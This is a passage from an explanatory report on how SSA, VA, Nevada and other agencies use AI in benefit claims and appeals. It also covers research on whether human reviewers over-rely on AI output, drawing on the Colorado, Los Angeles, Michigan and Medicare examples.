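Nearly everything that auditors and agencies have published about these tools concerns medical records. Disability claims can also depend on legal documents. A marriage certificate or adoption decree may entitle a family member to payments, and a guardianship order may determine who manages the claimant's money. The sources above describe AI and automation as reading the following:

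| Document | Social Security | VA |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | QDD | Death-benefit automation |
| Medical records | IMAGEN | Automated Decision Support |
| Military service records | None described | Automated Decision Support |
| Death certificate | None described | Death-benefit automation |
| Marriage, adoption, guardianship and court papers | None described | None described |

VA expects generative AI to take in and classify documents, which could eventually include legal papers. For now, the audits of medical summaries are weak evidence of how well software would read legal papers. A long medical file often repeats the same diagnosis, so a tool that misses it on one page may find it on another, but there may be only one copy of an adoption decree.

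The death-benefit audit comes closest to testing a legal question. Suppose a veteran's death certificate names a woman as his wife, but the couple had divorced and nobody told the funeral home. Software could read the certificate correctly and still pay the wrong person. The auditors found that automated decisions often did not list the evidence used to verify that a claimant was the surviving spouse. Without that list, the decision letter would not help anyone discover the mistake.

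Doctors increasingly use AI to write their notes in medical records, a practice covered by the National Academies' 2026 workshop *Artificial Intelligence and the Medical Record*. An examiner who checks a summary against such a note can confirm that they match, but not that the note correctly records what the patient said.

### Faster evidence or more human judgment

The agencies' first argument for these tools is that delay harms claimants. In August 2024, people applying for Social Security disability benefits waited an average of 231 days for a first decision, up from 110 in 2017. Many had no earnings while they waited. At 30 seconds a page, reading a 1,000-page file takes more than eight hours. The task force cites an estimate that about half of the evidence in such files repeats earlier reports, so a tool that reliably set aside duplicates could save half a working day without hiding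 any new information.

Paul Shute, a former VA official who directed its benefits automation, told The War Horse that gathering and understanding evidence took up about 86 percent of the time a claim was pending. By his account, software speeds up that work and leaves the judgment to the rater.

Both agencies have become faster. VA's average processing time fell from 141 days in January 2025 to 81 in April 2026, and it processed a record 3 million compensation and pension claims in fiscal 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims*. SSA reported cutting its disability backlog by 30 percent and the wait for a first decision by almost 45 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Social Security cuts backlog for disability claims by 30%, agency says*.

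It is hard to know how much of this is due to AI. VA also hired more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024 and then required overtime. SSA's commissioner credited working more closely with the states as well as technology.

The National Academy of Social Insurance's task force accepts that AI could help, but wants people to make the decisions. Its members included disability advocates, claimants' representatives, federal employees' unions, and staff from Microsoft and the insurer Unum. They argued that disabled people often fall outside the patterns software learns from, and that data sets frequently fail to identify them. An adjudicator can also weigh factors that are hard to quantify, such as a claimant's account of pain that medical tests do not fully explain. A claimant will struggle to challenge a system's result if it cannot be explained.

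Human decisions are inconsistent too. The National Academies' *Disability Adjudication Policy* (2026) notes that all state offices follow the same disability policy, but the task force reports that they vary widely in how often they order extra medical examinations. The task force also quotes experts who call human decision-making the "ultimate 'black box'". A well-tested tool might reveal that one office orders far fewer examinations than another for similar claimants.

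This is a good argument for using AI to find evidence and uneven treatment, but a much weaker one for letting AI decide claims, because a model trained on past decisions can learn their inconsistencies. The task force recommends using AI to find claims that an examiner would otherwise wrongly deny. It estimates that 48 percent of appealed initial denials eventually become approvals, though some of those claimants will have become sicker or found new evidence by then.

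The task force thought it was too early to assume that AI would make staff more productive. In the National Academy of Social Insurance's announcement of the report, Jack Smalligan, one of the task force's leaders, said SSA should put the group's safeguards into practice before cutting staff on the assumption that AI could fill the gap. The task force wanted any time saved to go to people whose claims are hard to document. A tool that can search a thousand pages does not help an uninsured applicant who has only 12 pages of records, but an examiner with a spare hour to track down a former doctor and arrange an examination might help a great deal.

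## How is AI used and checked in hearings and appeals?

Social Security mainly uses AI in its appeals system to check decisions that people have written, while Nevada's unemployment agency has AI write the ruling and a person check it. Disability claimants can usually get a fresh decision from someone new, as can some heirs. But the new adjudicator often works from the same file, so a mistake that AI made in it can survive several appeals.

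### Checking a judge's decision for mistakes

Insight is a web tool that checks Social Security hearing decisions for mistakes. Kurt Glaze, a Social Security Administration (SSA) attorney with an interest in computer science, proposed it in 2015. SSA then spent millions of dollars turning the prototype into a system for thousands of users, according to Glaze, Ho and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (2022).

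After a disability hearing, the judge gives instructions to a decision writer, who drafts the decision for the judge to review. The draft must answer up to five questions in a fixed order: whether the claimant is working, has a severe impairment, meets a listing, can do their old job, and can do any other job. Templates make the findings easy for software to locate. The Insight software extracts them, adds data from SSA's case system, and uses fixed rules and machine learning to look for about 30 kinds of problem. Most are contradictions within the decision or departures from agency policy.

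Suppose a draft denies a 56-year-old cook's claim under a rule for people aged 50 to 54. Insight can compare the rule with her date of birth and flag the mismatch. The decision writer can follow a link to the policy and correct the draft before the judge signs it. The correction could change the result, because the rules are more generous from age 55.

If nobody catches the mistake and the cook appeals, an analyst at the Appeals Council can run Insight on the signed decision. The analyst then recommends whether to affirm, modify or reverse the decision, or send it back to a judge. Insight does not suggest a remedy, and its screens carry a reminder for staff to treat each flag only as a starting point.

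Insight analyzes the decision and the case data, not the medical records. If the judge overlooked a surgeon's letter but wrote a consistent decision, Insight would probably flag nothing.

*The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies* (SSA Office of the Inspector General, 2019) reports the results of SSA's largest study of Insight, which covered about 50,000 cases in the first five months after all appeals staff could use it. Analysts who used Insight recorded 0.9 errors per case, compared with 0.7 for those who didn't, and their cases took 4.7 fewer days. Appeals judges and officers returned 12.6 percent of users' cases for more work, compared with 21.5 percent of nonusers' cases.

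These results are promising, but analysts chose whether to use Insight, and the more careful ones may have been more likely to use it. Another SSA study found that two types of flag were right more than 86 percent of the time. That figure does not cover the problems Insight missed. One user told the auditors about a decision with several legal errors and no flags.

The evidence from hearing offices is weaker. The auditors could not determine whether Insight had improved draft decisions or reduced the number the Appeals Council sent back, because SSA had not collected the necessary data. Of the 70 hearing-office users in the auditors' survey, only 7 said Insight made them faster, while 16 said it slowed them down. One user said most of the feedback came after the draft was finished, so fixing a problem meant rewriting part of it. The extra time may be worthwhile if it spares the claimant another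 year of appeals.

Glaze and colleagues cite internal SSA studies that also linked Insight to better work, but they acknowledge that formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy have been limited. Glaze created the tool and a co-author helped run the appeals office, so an independent study would be more convincing.

### Sorting cases and pages

The Social Security Administration (SSA) has also used AI to choose which hearing requests to handle first. An early model estimated each claimant's chance of winning, but SSA did not show adjudicators the estimates, in case they influenced the decision. A later SSA inventory describes a model called PATH, which identifies likely approvals and refers them to judges or senior adjudicators. Anyone who knows how PATH works can guess from a referral that it predicted approval, although this hint helps the claimant.

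Another tool uses image recognition to find duplicate pages in a hearing file, so that staff can mark them and judges have less to read. Its most damaging mistake would be to identify two similar but different pages as duplicates. For example, a clinic might use the same form for every visit, with only the date and one test result changing. If staff accepted the match without comparing the pages, the judge might never read the result that showed the claimant getting worse.

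It is unclear whether the Board of Veterans' Appeals or the Interior Board of Indian Appeals uses AI in its own work. Canada's Veterans Review and Appeal Board states publicly that its members and staff may use AI to find documents, write summaries and do research, but that AI does not make decisions.

### When a hearing transcript is wrong

SSA now records hearings with HeaRT, a system that uses generative AI to transcribe them. The agency expected to finish installing it nationwide by March 17, 2025, and to save about $5 million a year, according to SSA's *Social Security Announces AI Enhancements for Hearings Recordings* (2025). It called the transcripts "more accurate" but gave no error rate. Over 90 percent of hearings are now virtual, according to SSA's *70th Anniversary of the Social Security Disability Insurance Program* (2026), so poor connections could affect many transcripts.

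The recording matters more than the transcript in most cases. Under the regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *404.951 Official record*, SSA must record every hearing but must prepare an official typed copy only in certain situations, such as when a claimant sues in federal court. The court has to rely on that copy because its judges did not attend the hearing. Automatic transcripts could cause problems before a case reaches court if a decision writer uses one instead of listening to the recording.

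Staff must check a hearing transcript for accuracy before it goes to court, but the Social Security Administration's instructions for this check concentrate on gaps. Under *Preliminary Review and Placement of the Hearing Transcript(s)* (2023), an analyst should check the recording if a page has more than three inaudible passages, or if there is any gap in important testimony such as a medical expert's. This could miss a wrong word that leaves no gap, such as "fifty" where a claimant testified that she can stand for "fifteen" minutes. SSA wrote the instructions before the national rollout of HeaRT, for transcripts that a contractor typed and a proofreader certified. A human typist could also mishear "fifteen", but might mark an unclear word as inaudible where AI would supply a plausible one.

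If someone notices the mistake, staff can prepare a corrected transcript. But under the Social Security Administration's *Partial Omissions or Inaudible Portions in the Hearing Recording*, a judge who finds that an entire recording is missing or inaudible must hold another hearing, unless the claimant is going to win outright. The judge can't substitute a summary written from memory. In *Garver v. Kijakazi* (2022), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Alabama, the agency itself asked the court to send the case back because parts of the recording were inaudible.

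### Nevada's AI-written rulings

Unemployment insurance is a joint federal and state program, and states hear the appeals. Nevada's employment department began working with Google in September 2023 on a tool to draft its appeal rulings, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025).

Under Nevada's design, an official called a referee still holds the hearing, usually over Zoom. The AI then reads the transcript and documents, looks up the relevant law and past cases, and drafts a ruling. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, it can recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. The referee must check and sign the draft before it takes effect.

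Checking an AI draft is a different job from considering Insight's flags. An SSA judge has already reached a decision when Insight runs, so a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed problem leaves the judge's own work unchanged. The Nevada referee starts with a complete draft ruling, with reasons. If the AI overlooked an employer's letter, the referee has to remember the letter or go back through the documents to catch the omission. The referee has heard the witnesses, though, and can form a view of the case before reading the draft, which a disability examiner who sees only an AI summary can't do.

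Nevada's main safeguard is this check by two state workers. The contract also requires a 90 percent success rate, measured by how often state workers consider the AI's decision correct. In tests on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law and failed to use all the documents. The department's director, Christopher Sewell, said developers had fixed both problems, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

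At a 90 percent success rate, as many as 100 people in 1,000 appeals could have a wrong draft, and each would depend on the referee to notice. The true number could be higher, because any mistake the state workers missed during testing would count as a success.

Critics also object that Nevada does not have to get people's consent before it uses the tool on their appeals. State senator Dina Neal said the state was contracting away citizens' rights "without their knowledge". Another senator, Skip Daly, expected referees to grow comfortable with the tool and rely on it too much. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, considered Google's platform secure but also worried about over-reliance.

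A court might not be able to correct a referee's mistake. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024), an article about the project, points out that a Nevada district court cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's. If the AI writes that a worker quit and a hurried referee lets that stand, a judge may have to accept that finding, even if the judge would have found that the employer fired her.

Sewell replied that AI is only a tool and that people will review everything it produces. Sewell also argued that accuracy matters to the department because eligible people should get their benefits and because its rulings can end up in court.

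The state's best argument for using AI is speed, since people who have lost their jobs may badly need the money. Under the original plan, AI would write a ruling in five minutes, compared with an average of three hours by hand, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. By 2026 the department was saying that ruling by hand took from 10 minutes to several hours, and that checking an AI draft would add 10 to 30 minutes to the AI's five. On those figures, the simplest appeals could take longer with AI. A three-hour case would take 35 minutes at most, if half an hour is long enough to check the draft against the evidence. The backlog that prompted the project has also subsided.

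Accounts of Nevada's progress conflict. In *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an entry for a technology award, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation claimed that the tool had already cut the time to a decision by up to 75 percent. But in March 2026 The Nevada Independent reported that staff were still testing it on old appeals and planned to start using it within weeks. The 75 percent figure may come from those tests. By March 2026 the department had spent about $1.1 million of the project's $2.6 million budget. A later opinion column in The Nevada Independent treated the tool as already in use, so the rollout has probably happened. Reliable results from live cases are not yet available.

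### Routes and deadlines

Federal claimants may have more chances to get a decision changed than Nevada's unemployed workers, but heirs to trust property have far less time to act than disability claimants.

| Appeal | Usual deadline | Is it a fresh decision? |
|---|---|---|
| **Social Security** | | |
| Reconsideration | 60 days after receiving the notice | Yes, by a different state team |
| Hearing | 60 days | Yes, by an administrative law judge |
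| Appeals Council | 60 days | Usually not; it looks for errors in the judge's decision |
| Federal district court | 60 days | No |
| **Veterans Affairs** | | |
| Supplemental claim | One year, to keep the original claim date | Yes, but the veteran needs new and relevant evidence |
| Higher-level review | One year | Yes, by a senior reviewer, without new evidence |
| Board of Veterans' Appeals | One year | Yes |
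| Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims | 120 days | No |
| **Indian probate** | | |
| De novo review of an attorney decision maker's order | 30 days | Yes, by a judge |
| Rehearing of a judge's decision | 30 days | No, the same judge reconsiders it |
| Interior Board of Indian Appeals | 30 days after the rehearing ruling | No, the Board reviews the judge's decision |
| Petition to reopen | One year after discovering the error | Only if the petition succeeds |

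SSA assumes a notice arrives within five days of its date, so its claimants effectively have 65 days unless they can show it came later.

A veteran's best route depends on how the AI went wrong. Suppose VA's summary sheet leaves out a specialist's letter. If the letter was already in the claims folder, it does not count as new evidence, and a supplemental claim based on it alone would fail. A higher-level review would work better, because the reviewer looks at the same folder and the veteran can ask for a phone call to point out the letter. But if VA never obtained the letter, the higher-level reviewer can't consider it, and the veteran should send it in with a supplemental claim. The veteran needs to see the folder to know whether the letter is in it.

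Veterans filed 685,669 supplemental claims in fiscal 2025, up from 50,102 in fiscal 2019, and about half led to at least some relief, according to CCK Law's *Seven Years of the Appeals Modernization Act*. The firm, which represents veterans, also notes that the veterans court sends back about 80 percent of the Board decisions it reviews. This means that many mistakes get past the Board, but the 80 percent figure can't be applied to all its decisions because veterans tend to take their stronger cases to court.

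VA also plans to let veterans ask the Board for a decision as soon as possible by ticking a box on the appeal form. Veterans who tick it would not be able to change their type of review afterwards, according to PolicyRisk's *New Checkbox Speeds Up Veterans' Appeals to Board* (2026). A veteran who ticks the box before checking the folder could lose the chance to give the Board a missing document.

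### Finding out that AI was involved

M-25-21 does not give claimants or heirs a general right to know that an agency used AI in their cases. Whether they can see the output depends largely on where the agency keeps it.

Veterans have the best chance, because VA keeps the summary sheet in the claims folder and they can request a copy. They would still have to recognize that software produced it and compare it with their medical records. In probate, interested parties can look for the system's completeness results in the case record, but an overlooked heir won't know the record exists.

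Social Security claimants can examine the evidence in their files. If the agency adds evidence after a hearing, it sends a "proffer letter" so the claimant can respond before the judge decides. Claimants can now read these letters online, according to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication on retirement benefits. But an Insight flag or an IMAGEN search is not evidence, so a proffer letter probably wouldn't mention it. A claimant could receive a decision without learning which pages the examiner's search had found.

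Agencies' own inventories contain little information about appeals. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a database built from OMB's 2025 figures, lists 445 high-impact AI uses. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 and one in progress for another 78, and left the answer blank for 317. People may still have a right to appeal where the answer is blank. Disability claimants, for example, have that right whether or not their agency filled in the form.

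### How a mistake survives an appeal

A de novo reviewer who uses the same extracted dates, search results or summary as the first adjudicator may independently make the same mistake, and the second decision will then seem to confirm the first.

VA's AI-assisted memos on toxic exposure could cause this problem. Writing one by hand takes 30 to 60 minutes, according to Nextgov's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). Suppose the software misses a veteran's deployment near a burn pit and the employee who finishes the memo doesn't notice. A doctor relies on the memo and concludes that military service did not cause the veteran's lung disease. On appeal, the Board has a memo and a medical opinion that agree, although the opinion only repeats the memo's mistake. Someone could find the mistake, but only by comparing the memo with the veteran's service records.

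Even without AI, errors in a file can get through many reviews and go unaddressed until a claimant reaches federal court. Rene Martinez applied for Social Security benefits in 2017 and lost at the initial stage, on reconsideration, before an administrative law judge, at the Appeals Council and in district court. A federal appeals court then found that the administrative law judge might have relied on another person's medical records, The Indiana Lawyer reported. In a separate 2025 case, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania sent a claim back because a doctor's opinion that the judge had relied on was incomplete or inaccurate in the record.

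Reviewers may also have less time to find such errors. The Social Security Administration reported in July 2026 that its judges were completing nearly 20 percent more cases a day than a year earlier. If they work the same hours, they spend about one-sixth less time on each case. Better software or less paperwork may explain some of the difference, but judges may also be reading less of each file.

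A hearing lets the claimant correct the file in person. In the earlier example, the AI summary left out a specialist's report saying that the woman could not sit for more than an hour. She may never have seen the summary, but she can tell the judge about her back and, if asked who treated her, name the specialist. The judge can then look for the report. Earlier reviewers who worked only from the file had nothing to prompt them to look for it.

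De novo review can also give some heirs a chance to correct a document-reading error. Suppose a man leaves $280 in a trust account and no land, and his only heirs are twin nieces. The software marks one twin's birth certificate as a duplicate of the other's, and nobody notices. An attorney decision maker decides the case from the file and awards all the money to one niece. The other learns of the order from her sister and requests de novo review within 30 days. A judge who used only the extracted data would repeat the mistake, but the judge can hold a hearing, where both nieces could give evidence.

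## Do human reviewers rely too much on what AI tells them?

Reviewers often accept wrong AI output on questions they would have answered correctly without it. They also reject much correct output. In at least one workplace, staff resisted bad scores surprisingly well. No public experiment appears to have tested Indian probate staff, disability examiners or federal benefit judges, although an agency could have run one without publishing it. The closest evidence comes from unemployment adjudicators in Colorado, nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles and law students reviewing real court files.

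### Pilots, doctors and online volunteers

Psychologists first studied automation bias in settings such as aviation, where people supervised machines. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that both novices and experts made errors of omission and commission, and that training and instructions did not prevent these errors.

In medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) pooled several experiments and found that wrong advice from a computer raised the risk of a wrong decision by about 26 percent. If doctors working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, bad advice would raise the number to about 25.

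Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, mainly when the task was to make a decision. People with AI still tended to do better than people without it, but when the person and the AI disagreed, the person often failed to choose the better answer.

Many experiments on AI advice used participants with little reason to care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk for tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts doing their own kind of work. A few studies of experts on realistic tasks did find bias,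 but their evidence was much weaker.

This is encouraging for benefits agencies, whose reviewers are trained and know the work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) offers similar evidence. In an identification task, cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point followed wrong AI advice about 8 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for the general public. Those figures cover only the easy trials, so even the cadets sometimes accepted wrong advice on questions that should have given them little trouble.

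The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already thought well of AI. A BIA specialist can correct a misread date by typing a new one, but a disability examiner who doubts a summary may have to search hundreds of pages before correcting it.

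### Colorado's unemployment adjudicators

The Colorado trial comes closest to federal benefits work because the participants were government adjudicators working on past claims. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for claims from people who had quit their jobs. For example, a nurse might say she left because her ward was dangerously short of staff, while her employer says she gave no reason. The adjudicator would then have to send follow-up questions to one or both of them. The tool suggested topics and drafted the questions, which the adjudicator could edit, delete or add to.

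Eight adjudicators alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and together produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing whether AI had been used.

The tool made no clear difference to quality overall. It saved an average of four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. When adjudicators sent questions, they asked an average of 4.3 with the tool and 3.8 without it. Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and half thought it saved them time, so an agency that relied on a staff survey would have considered it a success.

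A comparison with old files would have been misleading too. The reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questions Colorado had originally sent in 54 percent of comparisons, and the originals in 31 percent. But they also preferred the drafts that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56 percent to 26. The adjudicators in the trial had no backlog, saw the relevant facts on one screen and knew that someone was studying their work. They may also have been better than average, since the agency chose them.

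SSA and VA could easily make the same mistake when they compare this year's AI-assisted decisions with those from an earlier year.

Magesh and colleagues did not plant errors in the drafts, so the trial can't show how many the adjudicators would have missed. There were some signs that the adjudicators kept thinking for themselves. All eight said editing the drafts was important. They also decided that a claim needed follow-up 87 percent of the time both with and without the tool, so having questions already drafted did not lead them to send questionnaires to more claimants.

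Two adjudicators said the tool often suggested topics they would have missed. Without AI, their drafts were worse than their colleagues', but the gap disappeared with it. This is promising for new or struggling staff, but the result comes from only two people.

The trial used a small open model because the claims data could not leave the state's own computers. That model was far weaker than the best ones available in 2026. A better model might have saved more time, but adjudicators might also have trusted it more, including when it was wrong.

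Errors had milder consequences than in most federal uses, because a poor question wastes a claimant's time, while a wrong birth date can change who inherits. The tool also prompted adjudicators to look for facts missing from the file, which the completeness check failed to do for the widow's fourth child.

### Caseworkers with an unreliable chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, did plant errors. They recruited 125 caseworkers, with about four years of experience on average, from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for benefits. These caseworkers do not decide claims, but they apply the same rules to a client's circumstances.

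Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food assistance program. One was whether a client could deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, which depends on the client's age and disability status. Thirty-one caseworkers worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong.

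| Accuracy of the chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' average score |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53 to 73% | 57% |
| 80 to 93% | 73% |
| 96 to 100% | 76% |

Even the worst chatbots helped on average, partly because the questions were so hard that caseworkers got only about half of them right on their own. But on the 35 questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, seeing one lowered caseworkers' scores by 18 percentage points, from 38 percent without a chatbot. A correct suggestion raised their scores to 73 percent.

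Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions. About 75% of caseworkers answered an easy question correctly on their own, but only about 30% did after seeing a wrong suggestion. Many evidently would have answered correctly without the chatbot.

The same caseworkers also trusted good advice too little. Even when every chatbot suggestion was correct, they got only 65 percent of the hard questions right. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau", because beyond a certain point a more accurate chatbot barely improved the caseworkers' answers.

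Both problems seem to have arisen because caseworkers could not tell a good chatbot from a bad one. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70 percent of its suggestions, and this share varied little with the chatbot's quality. If 90 of 100 suggestions were correct and a caseworker followed 70 percent at random, the caseworker would, on average, accept seven of the ten errors and reject 27 correct answers.

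Years in the job were only weakly related to accuracy. The chatbot saved almost no time, as the typical question took about 37 seconds with it and 38 without.

The experiment probably exaggerates how often a caseworker would be misled in practice, because participants were asked not to look anything up. A disability examiner can check the medical record, but one with a large backlog may not, and would then have little more to go on than the participants did. About 37 percent of participants failed a difficult test of whether they were reading the instructions carefully. The researchers kept them in the main results because caseworkers also get distracted on the job.

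In a separate 14-week trial of the chatbot in daily work, caseworkers tended to use it less as time went on, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. This runs against the National Academy of Social Insurance task force's worry that staff come to rely on a tool as they get used to it. However, caseworkers could choose whether to open the chatbot, whereas a VA rater receives the summary sheet with the claim.

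### Law students and real court files

In default judgments, as in uncontested probate cases, the person who would object is absent. When a company sues over an unpaid debt and the defendant never responds, the court can rule for the company after checking its papers. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case and have more than a dozen legal requirements to check.

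In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first measured how well human review works without AI by auditing 188 debt cases that the court had approved. At least 4 percent had a defect that should have blocked the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10 percent should have led to a smaller award, and 32 percent contained errors that the company should have had to correct first. In a random sample of 92 requests, six should have been rejected, but the court had rejected none.

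The researchers then gave case files to 66 law students, who had 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes for each case. In half the reviews, an AI assistant marked each requirement as satisfied or not and cited the supporting passage in the file. The students made the final decision on each requirement.

Students with the assistant answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. The gains were largest when they had to search pages of exhibits for a particular fact. Accuracy rose from 86 to 95 percent on the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt.

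The defects reviewers found are a better measure of whether they catch problems than overall accuracy is. The numbers below follow from the detection rates that Worledge and colleagues report.

| Requirement | Defects present | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the time limit | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 |
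| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Most of the improvement on defects came from one requirement, comparing the amounts in two documents. On the other requirements, the assistant mainly stopped students from objecting to valid cases. Unaided students wrongly rejected the date of last payment about 42 times, compared with about 23 times for students with AI. Avoiding these errors matters because a wrong objection in a disability case could mean months of delay. A single accuracy figure does not separate this benefit from that of catching missed facts.

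The students with AI caught most of the assistant's mistakes. On several requirements, they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly, but they lost less accuracy this way than they gained by following correct recommendations. On six of the seven requirements, they were slightly more accurate than either unaided students or the AI alone, though the differences from the AI alone were too small to be sure of.

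Some features of the trial may have favored one side or the other. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied, which would have hurt the slower, unaided students whenever the requirement was not met. But both groups worked from an explicit checklist and had more time than court staff, so the unaided students probably did better than a busy court would, and they did reject far more bad cases than the court had.

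Earlier trials of AI in legal work measured the finished product more than the reader's ability to catch mistakes. Worledge and colleagues describe one in which 59 law students did drafting assignments much faster with GPT-4, but the quality of their work changed little or not at all.

### Officials who follow the advice they already agree with

A reviewer can disagree with AI often and still be a poor check on it, depending on when they disagree. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants chose a teacher whose contract a school should not renew. Some saw an algorithm's prediction of how each teacher would perform, and others saw the same prediction from a human expert. In each case the prediction conflicted with other evidence about the teacher.

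Participants did not follow the algorithm's advice more than the expert's. This null result is important because automation bias should lead people to give extra weight to a machine's advice.

In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority that the Dutch public tends to stereotype negatively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants did this whether the advice came from a person or a machine.

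The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who are closer to benefits adjudicators, and found no selective adherence. It took place soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the scandal's effect might fade. Civil servants may also be less prone to selective adherence than the public.

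*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a mock system for predicting crime. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment, and explaining the recommendations did not change their trust. These officers would correct a bad recommendation if their own judgment was sound, but would miss an error that matched a mistaken hunch.

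In a disability case, an examiner who suspects that a claimant is exaggerating might accept an AI summary that lists only mild symptoms without checking it, but search the underlying records when the summary lists severe ones. Someone reading the agency's log would see that the examiner regularly checks the AI's work. They would have to compare many claimants' cases to notice that the examiner mostly checked summaries listing severe symptoms.

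Judges can be biased even without AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judging, lists studies of judges and jurors that found confirmation bias, a tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. Others found anchoring, in which a number seen early pulls a later estimate towards it. In asylum cases, approval rates vary enormously between judges even where cases are assigned at random. An AI draft might anchor a judge, but so might a staff attorney's memo. AI-assisted review should be compared with the work of an agency's existing reviewers, but few experiments have measured how well they perform under their normal caseload.

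### Child-welfare calls in Pennsylvania

Some of the best evidence that staff can resist a faulty tool comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate, and a tool gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time, a technical fault fed the tool some incorrect data, so the workers saw scores that were too high or too low.

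Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) later worked out what the scores should have been and found that the workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong. They overrode it even when doing so required a supervisor's approval.

The workers did not know about the fault, but they had heard the caller describe what was happening and could look up the family's history. A low score for a household with several earlier reports would have looked strange. The findings show that the workers were still forming their own view of each report after the tool arrived. They do not prove that every override was right, since nobody can be certain which families needed an investigation.

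An adjudicator who has read the medical evidence before seeing a score is much more likely to notice if the score looks strange than one who starts with the score or whose knowledge of the claimant comes from the same software.

### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan is the clearest example of what can happen without a human reviewer. In 2013 the state's unemployment agency introduced a fraud detection system that falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000, as Magesh and colleagues note. For most of these accusations, the software both identified a discrepancy and issued the finding of fraud. People who later sued said the system had sent questionnaires to online accounts they no longer used, then held their failure to reply against them.

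The state later reviewed the fraud findings it had made from 2013 to 2015. About 85 percent of those the software made alone were wrong, compared with about 44 percent of those in which staff played some part.

The error rate was therefore much lower when staff were involved, but still terrible. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors staff caught. At a 44 percent error rate, thousands of false accusations still went out after a state employee had been involved. An employee who saw a discrepancy on the screen could confirm that the numbers differed without asking whether the claimant or the employer had made an honest mistake.

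### Denials in Medicare's AI pilot

Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older and disabled people, is running a pilot called WISeR in which private companies use AI to assess doctors' requests for advance approval of procedures. Since January 2026, doctors in six states have needed this approval for more than a dozen procedures if they want to be sure that Medicare will pay. A human clinician must review every denial.

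Figures from Texas suggest that reviewers often disagree with the first result. The pilot there initially approved 62 percent of requests, and 84 percent after human review. Healthcare Dive took these numbers from a lawsuit that cited the Washington Post. Of every 100 requests, 38 were not approved at first, and reviewers then approved 22 of those, more than half, so they were not simply accepting the first results.

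The figures don't show why the result changed. Clinicians may have corrected the AI, or doctors may have supplied missing paperwork in the meantime. The figures also don't show whether the remaining 16 denials were right.

Government records are less reassuring. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained them by suing the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program. Two of the companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. That could be partly because the program is meant to cover procedures that CMS thought doctors often order unnecessarily.

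CMS had doubts about Virtix. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson's November 2026 article for Newsweek, describes letters the agency sent to four of the six companies. In March, CMS told Virtix that some decision letters were blank or incomplete, and that its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether the company was following the program's guidance. A clinician can notice a blank letter without seeing how the AI works. Either nobody looked at those letters after the clinical review, or somebody did and sent them anyway.

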